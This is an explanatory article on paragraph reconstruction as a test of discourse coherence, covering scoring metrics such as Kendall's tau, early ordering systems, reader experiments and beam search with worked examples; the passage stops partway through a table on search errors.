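# Restoring shuffled sentences as a test of discourse coherence in text generators

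## The task and its basic scores

In paragraph reconstruction, a computer program receives the sentences of a human-written paragraph in random order and has to restore the original order. Researchers in computational linguistics use the task to test discourse coherence, which is how well the sentences of a text connect into a whole that a reader can follow. They use it largely because paying people to judge the coherence of thousands of texts is expensive, whereas a program can score reconstructions against the original paragraphs. Text generators also have to order sentences in practice, as when a system that summarises several news articles decides which of its chosen sentences goes first.

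Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Discourse Coherence*, a draft chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate coherence with two short texts. "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul. She had to attend a conference" is coherent because the second sentence gives a reason for the first. If the second sentence is instead "She likes spinach", both sentences are still good English, but the reader has to look for a connection. Connections between nearby sentences make up local coherence. They distinguish this from global coherence, the conventional structure of a whole piece, such as the plot of a story or the methods and results of a scientific article.

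The following invented paragraph is short enough to work through by hand:

- (A) Mara's bicycle had a flat tyre.
- (B) She wheeled it to the shop on Elm Street.
- (C) The mechanic there found a nail in the tyre.
- (D) He patched the hole in ten minutes.

Most of the clues to its order are small words. "She" and "it" in B refer to Mara and her bicycle, which A introduces. "There" in C refers to the shop in B, and "he" in D refers to the mechanic in C. Cause and time also indicate the order. A flat tyre is a reason to visit a repair shop, the nail explains the hole, and a hole has to be found before it can be patched. The story would make sense in only one order even if full names replaced all the pronouns.

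Pronouns are difficult for a machine to use in restoring sentence order, because what they refer to depends on that order. Barzilay and Lapata (2008) faced this problem in *Modeling Local Coherence*, where they built a system that tracks people and things from sentence to sentence. Software that matches pronouns to their referents relies on the order of the nouns, so its accuracy drops to near chance on shuffled text. They therefore ran the software on the original text before shuffling the sentences, and acknowledged that this gave their system some information about the original order.

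The test assumes, as Barzilay and Lapata state, that the author's order is coherent, so a good model should rank it above a shuffled version. This assumption holds up very well for human readers, who told Wall Street Journal articles from shuffled copies 97.5% of the time in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (Laban, Dai and colleagues, 2021). The readers were members of the research team and one hired annotator with proofreading experience, so they were attentive, but the margin leaves little doubt.

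This assumption applies only to comparisons between the author's order and a random one, not to comparisons between two shuffled versions. Barzilay and Lapata included the original in every pair of texts in their data because they did not know how the shuffled versions compared with one another. Grading a restored order as nearly right requires a further assumption, stated by Lapata (2006) in *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering*, that acceptable orders should be fairly similar to the original. Whether the original is the only good order is a separate question, since a novelist might open with B and leave the reader wondering who "she" is.

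### Discrimination, insertion and reconstruction

Researchers have based three tasks of very different difficulty on this assumption. In the discrimination test, also called the shuffle test, the model is given an original text and one shuffled copy, for example A B C D and C A D B, and has to pick the original. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Barzilay and Lapata made up to 20 shuffled copies of each article in two collections, one of earthquake reports and one of aviation accident reports, which gave about 2,000 test pairs per collection.

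In the insertion task, the tester removes one sentence and the model has to find the gap it came from. If C is removed from a text with sentences A, B, C and D, the choices are before A, between A and B, between B and D, and after D. The tester repeats this for every sentence, and the score is the share of sentences the model puts back in their original place.

In full paragraph reconstruction, the program receives shuffled sentences and must put them in order without candidate orders to choose from. Some versions of the task supply the first sentence.

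In *A Cross-Domain Transferable Neural Coherence Model*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2019) trained a network to score pairs of neighbouring sentences and tested it on Wall Street Journal articles. Their best version picked the original over its shuffled copy in 95.5% of discrimination pairs, but put only 33.8% of removed sentences back in the right place. Xu and colleagues explain that a long text and its shuffled copy differ in many places, which gives the model many chances to detect an error, while the candidates in the insertion task differ only in the position of one sentence.

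When n sentences are shuffled at random, any two that were originally adjacent have a 1 in n chance of ending up side by side in the right order. There are n − 1 such pairs, so on average fewer than one survives, however long the text is. A shuffled paragraph of 16 sentences has 15 joins between sentences, and about 14 of them are wrong. A model that detects only a few bad joins will still pass the discrimination test. In reconstruction, the model has to get the joins right itself, and Xu and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate along the way.

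Reconstruction also has many possible answers. Four sentences can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and n sentences in n! orders (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n).

| Sentences | Possible orders | Orders if the first sentence is given | Pairs of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 5,040 | 28 |
| 16 | about 20.9 trillion | about 1.3 trillion | 120 |

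The last row is a realistic case. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Neural Net Models of Open-domain Discourse Coherence*, tested their models on 984 Wikipedia paragraphs of at least 16 sentences each and supplied the first sentence of each paragraph. A computer that scored a million orders a second would need about 15 days to try every order of the remaining sentences in one 16-sentence paragraph, and some 40 years for 984 such paragraphs. Programs therefore build an order piece by piece and examine only a tiny part of the possibilities. They usually use beam search, which adds one sentence at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best partial orders.

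### Four scores for a restored order

Suppose a program returns the example paragraph as A C D B: "Mara's bicycle had a flat tyre. The mechanic there found a nail in the tyre. He patched the hole in ten minutes. She wheeled it to the shop on Elm Street." The order is wrong, but the first sentence is in the right place and the mechanic's two sentences are still together. How well this answer does depends on which of four scores is used.

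The perfect match ratio is the share of paragraphs that the program restores to exactly the right order. Each paragraph scores 1 or 0, and the order A C D B scores 0.

Positional accuracy is the share of sentences that stand in exactly their original position. Here only A does, so the score is 1/4.

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall described in 1938 as a way to compare two rankings, depends on pairs of sentences. An inversion is a pair that stands in the opposite order to the original. With n sentences there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if I is the number of inversions, then

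τ = 1 − 2I / (n(n − 1)/2)

The six pairs in the example are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. In the answer A C D B, sentence B comes after both C and D, so BC and BD are inversions and the other four pairs are in order. Tau is 1 − (2 × 2)/6 = 0.33, on a scale from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for the original order. Lapata defines I as the smallest number of swaps of adjacent sentences that restores the original order, which equals the number of inversions. A C D B takes two swaps, B with D and then B with C.

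The neighbour rate is the share of adjacent sentence pairs in the original text that are still adjacent and in the same order after restoration. For a text ABCD, the original pairs are AB, BC and CD, so if only CD survives, the score is 1/3. Laban and colleagues call nearly the same quantity the fraction of correct sentence transitions.

Other answers to the same paragraph bring out how the scores differ:

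| Answer | Perfect match | Positional accuracy | Kendall's tau | Neighbour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B A C D | 0 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| A C D B | 0 | 1/4 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| B C D A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| D C B A | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

*Non-Autoregressive Sentence Ordering* (2023) uses the case in the fourth row to show the limits of positional accuracy. Moving A to the end shifts every other sentence by one place, and the score falls to 0 even though B, C and D still follow one another correctly. Li and Jurafsky thought position scoring was too harsh for this reason, so they chose tau.

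For a whole test set, researchers average over paragraphs. Prabhumoye, Salakhutdinov and Black (2020) give the formulas in *Topological Sort for Sentence Ordering*. They average positional accuracy within each text first and then across texts, so a five-sentence story counts as much as a long abstract. They report the perfect match ratio and positional accuracy as percentages but tau as a plain number, which is common but can confuse newcomers. On five-sentence stories, their system had a perfect match ratio of 20.32, a positional accuracy of 52.23 and a tau of 0.60. This means it restored a fifth of the stories perfectly, put about half of the sentences in the right place, and inverted an average of two of the ten sentence pairs in each story.

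Each score should also be reported with its chance level. For a blind shuffle of four sentences, the average tau is 0, and positional accuracy and the neighbour rate both average 1/4. Supplying the first sentence raises these figures, because every pair that includes it is automatically in order. If A is given, the six remaining orders have an average tau of 0.5 and an average positional accuracy of 1/2. The answer A C D B, with a tau of 0.33 and a positional accuracy of 1/4, then scores below the average blind guess. The average tau of a blind guess after a given first sentence is 2/n, which is 0.125 for 16 sentences. High values of tau are also rare. Among the possible orders of an eight-sentence text, Lapata counted one with a tau of 1, one with −1, and 3,736 with 0.07.

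The appendix to Li and Jurafsky's paper prints the denominator of tau as N × (N − 1), without the division by 2. With that denominator, a fully reversed text would score 0 instead of −1, and a blind guess would score above 0.5. Their best model scored 0.256, which would be far worse than guessing on that scale, so the printed formula is almost certainly a mistake and the results follow the standard definition.

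### The probability of a sentence

To put shuffled sentences in order, a program needs a way to judge which sentence best follows another. Many systems use a language model, which assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, another draft chapter of the textbook, introduce the idea with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely next words and "refrigerator" is not. A model learns these probabilities from large amounts of ordinary text, so nobody has to label anything as coherent or incoherent.

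The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given all the words before it. Suppose that after sentence A a model gives "She" a probability of 0.1, then "wheeled" 0.01, then "it" 0.5. The opening "She wheeled it" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Such products soon become too small to handle, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the sum is about −7.6, and a sum closer to zero means more likely text. Because each probability depends on sentence A, the result reflects how well the new words follow from it. After a sentence about the weather, "She" would probably get a lower probability.

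Log probability is enough for the discrimination test. Laban and colleagues had language models compute it for an article and its shuffled copy, and took the less probable version to be the shuffled one. The comparison is fair because both versions contain the same sentences. Choosing the next sentence in a reconstruction is harder because the candidates differ in words and length. Every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so sentence D, with seven words, has an advantage over B, with nine, that is unrelated to coherence. Rare words also lower a sentence's probability, regardless of coherence.

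Even after a correction for length and rare words, a sentence's probability may not match its coherence. Xu and colleagues observe that an incoherent next sentence is generally hard to predict, but a coherent one can be too. For example, a sentence saying that the mechanic on Elm Street had found a fish hook in the tyre would follow from B just as well as the one about the nail, but a language model would probably rate it much less likely.

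## First ordering systems and the check of Kendall's tau against readers, 2003-2009

Lapata (2003), in *Probabilistic Text Structuring*, described a system that learned from a collection of texts on one subject which sentences tend to follow which, without having to predict every word. It then searched for the most likely order of new sentences. She designed it for programs that write by reusing existing text, such as a summariser that takes one sentence from each of six news articles and so has no original order to copy.

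### Predicting the next sentence

In *Domain-Independent Shallow Sentence Ordering*, Nahnsen (2009) describes a system that predicts the next sentence from the one before it. The system reduces each sentence to its verbs, nouns and dependencies, which are grammatical links between words, such as the link between "patched" and its object "hole". It estimates from training texts how likely a sentence with one set of these features is to come straight after a sentence with another set.

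In the bicycle story, sentence C contains the verb "found" and D contains "patched". If repair stories in the training texts often have "found" in one sentence and "patched" in the next, and seldom the reverse, the program gives D a higher probability after C than C after D. Verb pairs are useful clues because they reflect plausible sequences of actions, according to *Content Modeling Using Latent Permutations* (Chen, Branavan and colleagues, 2009). The program has no other information about punctures. A word pair that never occurred in neighbouring training sentences provides almost no evidence about order, so the program needs a large collection of texts on the same subject as the new sentences.

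The program must then join the sentences into the chain whose probabilities have the highest product. The survey *Unsupervised Models of Text Structure* (Louis, 2010) cites a 2004 proof that this problem is NP-complete, like finding the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method solves every large case quickly. Lapata's 2003 system used a greedy search, which takes the most probable sentence at each step and never revises earlier choices.

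A greedy search can miss the best order even when the probabilities are sensible. Suppose that the program has already placed A first and that the training texts gave these invented probabilities:

| Sentence just placed | B next | C next | D next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | – | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | – | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

C scores well after A because both mention the tyre. The greedy search therefore takes C, then D, and has only B left, which gives A C D B with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02. The author's order, A B C D, has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, nearly four times as high, but the search rules it out at the first step by taking C. A beam search that keeps two partial orders would find it.

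### Why Lapata chose Kendall's tau

Lapata compared her system's orders with those of the original texts and with the orders that people produced for the same task. Two people seldom put a dozen sentences in exactly the same order, so she needed a measure of how far apart two orders are. She chose Kendall's tau, based on an argument in a statistics textbook by David Howell. According to Karamanis and Mellish's *Using a Corpus of Sentence Orderings Defined by Many Experts* (2005), she was the first to use such a distance measure to estimate automatically how close a program came to several human judges.

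Spearman's rank correlation, the better-known alternative, depends on how many places each item has moved. In her 2006 article, Lapata preferred tau partly because it is easier to interpret. Tau is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of sentences is in the original order, minus the chance that it is not. For the answer A C D B, that is 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. Spearman's coefficient for the same answer is 0.4, which is harder to express as a statement about sentences. Tau also suits small experiments better, because Spearman's coefficient tends to underestimate the true correlation when there are few data points. Tau drops to 0.24 when a system swaps the first and last of ten items, and Lapata accepted this because a document that opens with its conclusion is seriously damaged.

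A tau between a program and a person is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Karamanis and Mellish followed Lapata's method and used agreement among experts as an upper bound and random orders as a lower bound. They took 16 sets of six sentences describing museum objects, which an archaeologist had ordered for an earlier study, and asked three more archaeologists to order the same sets from a given first sentence. The original expert and two of the new ones agreed with one another at an average tau of 0.72. The third new expert followed a rigid scheme and agreed with the others at only 0.19 to 0.30, so Karamanis and Mellish left that expert out of the average. Random orders scored 0.34 against the remaining three, almost exactly the 2/6 expected by chance when the first sentence is given.

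They then tested four rules for picking an order, all of which favour putting sentences that mention the same things next to each other. The best rule scored 0.63, about three quarters of the way from random guessing to the agreement between experts. The simplest rule, which only penalises neighbouring sentences with nothing in common, scored 0.49, less than half of the way.

### Topics and the transitions between them

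Louis gives the example of a text whose paragraphs change places. The text becomes much less coherent, but a system that scores only neighbouring sentences is unlikely to detect this, because sentences keep the same neighbours except where paragraphs meet.

Barzilay and Lee (2004), in *Catching the Drift*, started instead from the topics of a text. News reports about earthquakes usually describe the casualties before the rescue efforts, and Reuters reports often end by listing earlier quakes. They built a program that learns such patterns from raw articles, without hand-labeled topics, and called the result a content model.

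A content model is a hidden Markov model, which treats a text as the visible product of a sequence of hidden states. Here each state is a topic with its own typical words and a probability of following each of the other topics.

The program learns the topics from 100 articles on one subject. It first replaces names, numbers and dates with general markers, so that reports of different earthquakes, for example, look more alike. It then groups sentences that share many word pairs. One group from the earthquake articles contained sentences giving the epicentre's distance from a capital city. The program puts very small groups into a leftover category, on the assumption that they are digressions.

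Each group then becomes a topic with a small language model that estimates the probability of each word from the word before it. In the leftover topic, a word pair has a high probability if it is improbable under every ordinary topic.

The program also estimates how likely one topic is to follow another. For the probability of moving from casualties to rescue work, it counts the articles in which a rescue sentence comes directly after a casualty sentence and divides by the number of articles that mention casualties. If 80 articles mention casualties and 60 of them have a rescue sentence directly after a casualty sentence, the probability is 60/80 = 0.75, before a small correction for rare cases.

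The first grouping ignores a sentence's position, which causes mistakes. "The temblor injured dozens" is the main news at the start of a report, but at the end it probably refers to an earlier earthquake. The program therefore moves each sentence to the topic that best fits both its words and the topics of the surrounding sentences, then recalculates all the probabilities. It repeats this until the groups stabilize or it reaches a set number of rounds. The finished models had between 32 and 95 topics.

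To order new sentences, the program calculates the probability of every permutation and picks the most probable one. Sentence length and rare words don't bias the comparison, because for any given assignment of sentences to topics, the word probabilities multiply to the same number in every order and only the probabilities of the transitions between topics change.

Barzilay and Lee scored every possible sentence order for each of 500 test texts in this way, which takes a lot of computation even for short articles. A text of ten sentences has about 3.6 million possible orders, and one of fourteen, the average length of their reports on armed clashes, has about 87 billion.

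### Results in five domains

The test texts came from five domains, 100 from each. Four were collections of Associated Press articles, one each on earthquakes, clashes between armies and rebels, drug crime, and finance. The fifth consisted of aviation accident reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board. Barzilay and Lee compared their content model with two other systems trained on the same articles. One was an improved version of Lapata's system that replaced its greedy search with a more thorough one. The other was a plain bigram language model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. Moving a sentence doesn't change the word pairs inside it, so a bigram model can distinguish two orders only by the words where sentences meet.

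| Domain | Content model: perfect match | Content model: tau | Lapata's system: perfect match | Lapata's system: tau | Bigram model: perfect match | Bigram model: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 72% | 0.81 | 24% | 0.48 | 4% | 0.27 |
| Clashes | 48% | 0.64 | 27% | 0.41 | 12% | 0.25 |
| Drugs | 38% | 0.45 | 27% | 0.49 | 11% | 0.24 |
| Finance | 96% | 0.98 | 18% | 0.75 | 66% | 0.74 |
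| Accidents | 41% | 0.44 | 10% | 0.07 | 2% | 0.19 |

The content model restored the most texts exactly in all five domains. When it did not restore a text exactly, it still usually ranked the original order near the top. Barzilay and Lee measured this by the original's rank among all permutations, where 0 is best. The average rank was 2.67 for earthquake reports, against 485 for the bigram model, and 11 for accident reports, against 974. They could not calculate a rank for Lapata's system because it does not score every permutation.

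Barzilay and Lee suggest that their model did better because it captures the structure of the whole text, while the other two use only neighbouring words or sentences. That is plausible, but the comparison put Lapata's system at a disadvantage, as they acknowledge. Her system relies on combinations of particular words, most of which occur rarely or never in 100 articles, and she had designed it for a larger collection.

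A weakness of the content model is that its accuracy depends heavily on the number of topics. On the earthquake reports it restored 72% of texts exactly with 64 topics, but 50% with 60 and 57% with 80. Barzilay and Lee tuned the number separately for each domain on 20 additional articles, so the high scores depend on having suitable articles for tuning as well as training.

A content model also transfers badly from one subject to another. Nahnsen reproduces figures from Barzilay and Lapata's 2008 article for the easier discrimination test, in which guessing gives 50%. A content model trained and tested on accident reports picked the original over a shuffled copy in 75.8% of pairs. When it was trained on earthquake reports instead, the figure fell to 31.7%. This is far worse than guessing, so the patterns it learned from earthquake reports led it to wrong choices.

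Nahnsen tried to avoid this dependence with simpler clues, including one from a database of verb pairs in which one action normally happens before the other. On its own, this clue identified the original in 60.4% of pairs for accident reports and 47.1% for earthquake reports. Accident investigators recount events in the order they happened, whereas news writers tend to put the most important event first. Knowing that a hole must be found before it can be patched therefore helps with a chronological story but is of little use for a newspaper report. Because content models did so well on the earthquake reports, Nahnsen concluded that topics probably determine their order.

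Chen and colleagues replaced the step-by-step transitions with one probability distribution over whole topic orders. The distribution was centred on a typical order for the domain, and each topic was confined to one block of text. On encyclopedia articles about cities and reviews of phones, their model averaged a tau of 0.602, against 0.267 for the content model, although they shuffled whole sections rather than sentences.

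### When two scores disagree

In the table's finance results, the bigram model restored 66% of the reports exactly and Lapata's system only 18%, yet their average taus were nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.75. The averages are close because the imperfect orderings from Lapata's system were much closer to the original order. A perfectly restored report has a tau of 1, so the bigram model's 66 perfect reports contribute 0.66 to its average, and the other 34 need an average tau of only about 0.24 to bring it to 0.74. The 82 reports that Lapata's system restored imperfectly must have averaged about 0.70.

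The bigram model either got a report exactly right or put its sentences far out of order, while Lapata's system was seldom exactly right but usually close. Finance reports are highly repetitive, and each distinct word in Barzilay and Lee's collection of them occurs 12.8 times on average, compared with 4.1 in the drug reports. This repetition may explain why the words where one sentence meets the next were often enough to identify the complete order.

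Exact matches and tau also rank the systems differently in two other domains. On drug reports, the content model restored more texts exactly than Lapata's system, 38% against 27%, but had a slightly lower tau. By the same arithmetic, the content model's imperfect orders had an average tau of about 0.11, not much better than chance, compared with about 0.30 for Lapata's system. On accident reports, Lapata's system had more exact matches than the bigram model but a lower tau, 0.07 against 0.19.

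A summariser that usually puts sentences in nearly the right order might well be more useful than one whose orderings are either perfect or very poor. That depends on whether readers notice the difference between a tau of 0.7 and one of 0.2, which nobody had tested as of 2004.

### Ratings and reading times

Lapata's 2006 article reports two experiments with readers. By then several research groups had adopted tau, but no study had compared it with human judgements. She shuffled human-written texts by known amounts instead of using the output of real systems, because a system might produce mostly good or mostly bad orders, and readers might mark it down for clumsy sentences rather than bad ordering.

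She took eight texts of eight sentences each from Barzilay and Lee's collection. An eight-sentence text has 29 possible values of tau, one for each number of inversions from 0 to 28. Testing every value for every text would have required 232 versions, so she divided the range into eight bands and drew one order at random from each band for each text, which gave 64 versions.

Volunteers read the texts online and rated how comprehensible each was on a scale from 1 to 7. All were native English speakers, and none was a linguist. Each person saw one version of each of the eight texts, so nobody could compare two orders of the same sentences. After exclusions, 179 raters remained, about 22 for each version.

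Average ratings fell with tau, from 5.35 in the band closest to the original order to 3.97 in the band closest to a full reversal. The correlation between tau and a version's average rating was r = 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. For comparison, Lapata correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores, and the mean correlation was 0.56. She concluded that tau matches people's ratings almost as well as people's ratings match one another's.

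The comparison slightly favors tau. Its correlation of 0.45 is with ratings averaged over about 22 people, which smooths out individual moods and misreadings, while the 0.56 is the correlation between a single rater and an average. Agreement also varied greatly between raters, from almost nothing to 0.94. Tau accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the average ratings (0.45 squared). The rest comes from other factors, such as the subject of the text or which sentences moved.

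The averages for the separate bands also show where tau is informative:

| Band, from highest tau to lowest | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.35 |
| 2 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 4.93 |
| 4 | 4.47 |
| 5 | 4.38 |
| 6 | 4.21 |
| 7 | 4.03 |
| 8 | 3.97 |

Readers rated the first band significantly higher than every other. The second to fifth bands did not differ significantly from one another, though all four were rated above the last three. If the bands were equally wide, the second to fifth cover values from about 0.75 down to −0.25. Most scores of ordering systems from these years fall in that range, including those of Lapata's system and the bigram model on finance reports. With only eight texts in each band, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. It is still good evidence that readers notice when an order is nearly perfect, but much weaker evidence that they would notice tau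 rising from 0.2 to 0.5.

Another drawback of ratings is that a reader may give a text a low score because the subject is unfamiliar or dull. To avoid this problem, Lapata's second experiment measured reading time, which people cannot easily adjust to suit their opinions. Psychologists had found that less coherent texts take longer to read, because the reader has to work out the missing connections.

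Thirty-two new participants read texts one sentence at a time in the laboratory, pressing the space bar when they understood each sentence. A yes/no question after each text checked that they were paying attention. Lapata used the same eight originals, with one high-tau, one medium-tau and one low-tau version of each. She discarded the 12.3% of the data where the reader answered the question wrongly, and trimmed extreme reading times.

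Readers took an average of 5.8 seconds per sentence for high-tau versions, 6.5 for medium and 7.3 for low. Tau and reading time had a correlation of r = −0.48, so a higher tau went with quicker reading. As with the ratings, the high-tau versions differed reliably from the other two, but the medium and low versions did not differ significantly from each other.

The best evidence in the article is that two such different measurements gave correlations of almost the same size, which makes it unlikely that the raters were merely reacting to dull subjects. Lapata recommended tau for tracking progress while building a system and for comparing systems on the same input, but did not regard it as a replacement for human evaluation.

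Lapata replaced every pronoun that referred to something outside its own sentence with the name of that thing, and she left out texts containing connectives such as "but" and "therefore". In the bicycle story, "She wheeled it to the shop" would become "Mara wheeled the bicycle to the shop". She did this so that moving a sentence would not leave a "she" or a "therefore" with nothing to refer to. This also removed some of the most obvious damage from shuffling, which may be why readers gave even the worst versions an average score close to the middle of the scale.

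One of her examples is a report on the arrest of 18 people accused of smuggling hashish. The badly ordered version starts with the smuggling route and ends with the arrests, but each sentence can stand alone and the reader can still piece the story together. A shuffled story full of pronouns would probably be much harder to follow, because moving one sentence can leave several others unclear. The experiments therefore do not show how closely tau would match readers' difficulty with such a text.

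All eight texts were also news or accident reports of the same length. Lapata compared each version only with the text's original order, although she noted that a set of sentences may have several acceptable orders. A version that differed from the original but read just as well would have had a low tau and a high rating. Any such versions among the 64 would have lowered the correlation, so it might have been above 0.45 with several reference orders for each text.

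## Reconstruction from a given first sentence: the protocol of Li and Jurafsky, 2016-2017

Barzilay and Lapata's earthquake and accident reports became a common benchmark for coherence models. By 2016, there was little room for improvement on the discrimination test, in which a model has to pick the original report over a shuffled copy. Li and Jurafsky's neural network picked the original in 93.0% of the accident pairs and 99.2% of the earthquake pairs, about 96% on average, compared with 92% for the best earlier system in their comparison. They concluded that this version of the test was solved and urged other researchers to move to full paragraph reconstruction, a task Lapata had used in 2003, and to use paragraphs on any subject. Their article first appeared online in June 2016, and the final version in September 2017.

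Li and Jurafsky's own results gave another reason to distrust the old benchmark. They trained their network to tell genuine windows of consecutive sentences from windows in which they had replaced a sentence at random. On shuffled Wikipedia paragraphs, this method picked the original in only 71.5% of pairs, compared with 68.6% for the entity grid, Barzilay and Lapata's system for tracking people and things from sentence to sentence. They attribute the low accuracy to Wikipedia's range of subjects, since random replacements can cover much of what might go wrong in a hundred earthquake reports but only a tiny part of what might go wrong in an encyclopedia.

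The classifier was also impractical for reconstruction because it rates a sentence using the sentences on both sides of it, and a program that rebuilds a paragraph from left to right has not yet chosen the next sentence. Li and Jurafsky therefore used text generators instead, which predict one sentence from another.

### Scoring the next sentence

Li and Jurafsky compared three generators. The simplest is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which one neural network reads a sentence and another predicts the next sentence word by word. The topic-based generator also uses the topic of each sentence. It finds topics with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method for unlabelled text, and models how topics follow one another, much as Barzilay and Lee's content model did.

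For each sentence, the latent-variable generator draws a list of numbers, the latent variable, from a probability distribution that depends on the previous sentence's variable and on the earlier text. These numbers influence the prediction of every word. Training determines what they stand for, without ready-made topics, so they can carry information from further back than the previous sentence.

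A generator can also score a sentence that somebody else wrote, because it assigns a probability to any sequence of words. Li and Jurafsky turned these probabilities into a coherence score in three versions. Let s be the sentence already placed, t the candidate for the next place, and N(s) and N(t) their lengths in words. The forward score is the log probability of the candidate, divided by its length so that short sentences lose their advantage:

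log p(t | s) / N(t)

The two-way score adds the log probability of the earlier sentence given the later one, which comes from a separate model trained to predict backwards:

log p(t | s) / N(t) + log p(s | t) / N(s)

Both scores still favour sentences made of common words, which are probable in any context. The mutual-information score therefore subtracts the probability that a plain language model gives each sentence on its own:

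[log p(t | s) − log p(t)] / N(t) + [log p(s | t) − log p(s)] / N(s)

Each bracket measures how much one sentence raises the probability of its neighbour, a quantity called pointwise mutual information. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference and negative if it makes the neighbour less likely.

The bicycle story shows why the corrections matter. Suppose that the program has just placed B ("She wheeled it to the shop on Elm Street") and must choose between C ("The mechanic there found a nail in the tyre") and D ("He patched the hole in ten minutes"). These figures are invented:

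| Quantity | C after B | D after B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the candidate, given B | −29.7 | −22.4 |
| The same per word (forward score) | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| Log probability of B, given the candidate, per word | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Two-way score | −6.6 | −6.7 |
| Plain log probability of the candidate, per word | −4.3 | −3.5 |
| Plain log probability of B, per word | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Mutual-information score | 1.5 | 0.6 |

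D has a big lead in raw probability, mostly because it is two words shorter. It keeps a slight lead per word because "mechanic" and "nail" are rarer than anything in D. Adding the backward prediction puts C narrowly ahead. Only the mutual-information score clearly favors C, since B raises the log probability of C by 1.0 per word and that of D by only 0.3.

The subtraction came from earlier work on chatbots. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on film subtitles and asked it "what is your name". It ranked "I don't know" first, with a log probability of −0.91 per word, ahead of "My name is Robert" at −1.55. "I don't know" is a fairly likely reply to almost anything. When Li and colleagues subtracted the plain probability of each reply, the BLEU score, which measures word sequences shared with human replies,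 rose from 4.31 to 4.86 on Twitter conversations.

The subtraction can make a chatbot's replies ungrammatical, because it penalises fluent sentences along with common ones. Paragraph reconstruction avoids this problem because people have already written all the sentences. *PromptNCE* (2026) tested whether large language models can estimate the same quantity, the pointwise mutual information of two texts, from prompts alone, for example by estimating the probability of one text with and without the other.

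Li and Jurafsky reported mutual-information scores for a few short texts. After "Mary ate some apples", the sentence "She likes apples" scored 2.03, "She likes pears" 0.27 and "She likes Paris" −1.35. Two sentences about George Washington scored 1.48 when his election came first and 0.72 when his achievements in office came first. These examples suggest that repeated words and the order of events both affect the score, but there are fewer than ten comparisons, all chosen by hand. The scale is also unstable, since the "She likes apples" pair appears twice, with scores of 2.03 and 3.06.

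### Beam search on the bicycle story

Once it has a score for each pair of neighbours, the program looks for the order with the highest total. Suppose that the tester supplies A ("Mara's bicycle had a flat tyre") as the first sentence and that the model gives these scores:

| Sentence just placed | B next | C next | D next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| B | – | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | – | 1.4 |
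| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |

A greedy search again puts C after A (1.2), D after C (1.4) and the leftover B at the end (0.1), so it returns A C D B with a total of 2.7.

A beam search with a beam of two goes as follows:

| Step | Partial orders and their totals | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A C 1.2, A B 1.0, A D 0.1 | A C, A B |
| 2 | A C D 2.6, A B C 2.5, A B D 1.6, A C B 1.4 | A C D, A B C |
| 3 | A B C D 3.9, A C D B 2.7 | A B C D |

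After the second step, the wrong order A C D still has the highest score. It falls behind at the third step, because B is the only sentence left and fits badly after D. The beam also contains A B C, and adding D to it scores 1.4. The result, A B C D, is the author's order and has the highest total of all six possible orders.

Li and Jurafsky used a beam of 10, which falls between a greedy search (a beam of one) and an exhaustive search (a beam wide enough to hold every partial order). For a paragraph of 16 sentences with the first one given, the program scores 15 candidates at the first step, 10 × 14 at the second, 10 × 13 at the third, and so on. The total is 1,065 partial orders, compared with 1.3 trillion possible complete orders.

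The mutual-information correction matters mainly during the search, when the beam compares partial orders that contain different sentences. Without it, the beam could fill up with orders that use the sentences with the highest unconditional probability first. The correction affects complete orders less. With the first sentence fixed, every complete order uses each of the other sentences exactly once as a "next" sentence, so the forward half of the formula subtracts the same total from every order. The backward half leaves out only the last sentence, so the correction differs between two complete orders only by the unconditional probability of their final sentences. This may be why it added only one to two percentage points in the discrimination test on Wikipedia, where the model compares complete texts. The sequence-to-sequence model, for example, went from 82.1% to 84.0%.

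Supplying the first sentence suits this kind of score, which rates a sentence only in relation to a neighbour. The first sentence has no predecessor, so the program cannot use the score directly to choose it.

### Search errors and model errors

When a program returns a wrong order, the cause may be a search error or a model error. To tell which, the tester scores the author's original order with the same model and compares the two totals. If the original scores higher, the search missed a better order, which is a search error. If the wrong order scores higher, it is a model error, and a wider beam cannot correct it.

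The greedy search on the bicycle story made a search error, because it returned A C D B, which scored 2.7, when the original order scored 3.9. If the model had given C only 0.2 after B instead of 1.5, the original would total 2.6. A C D B, still at 2.7, would then be the best of the six orders, and even a perfect search would return it.

Soricut and Marcu (2006), in *Discourse Generation Using Utility-Trained Coherence Models*, counted how often a search returned an order that scored lower than the original. They ran several search methods with the same models on the earthquake and accident reports. For their version of Barzilay and Lee's content model, the results on earthquake reports were:

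| Search method | Search errors found | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0% | 0.39 |
| Beam of 100, with look-ahead | 0% | 0.39 |
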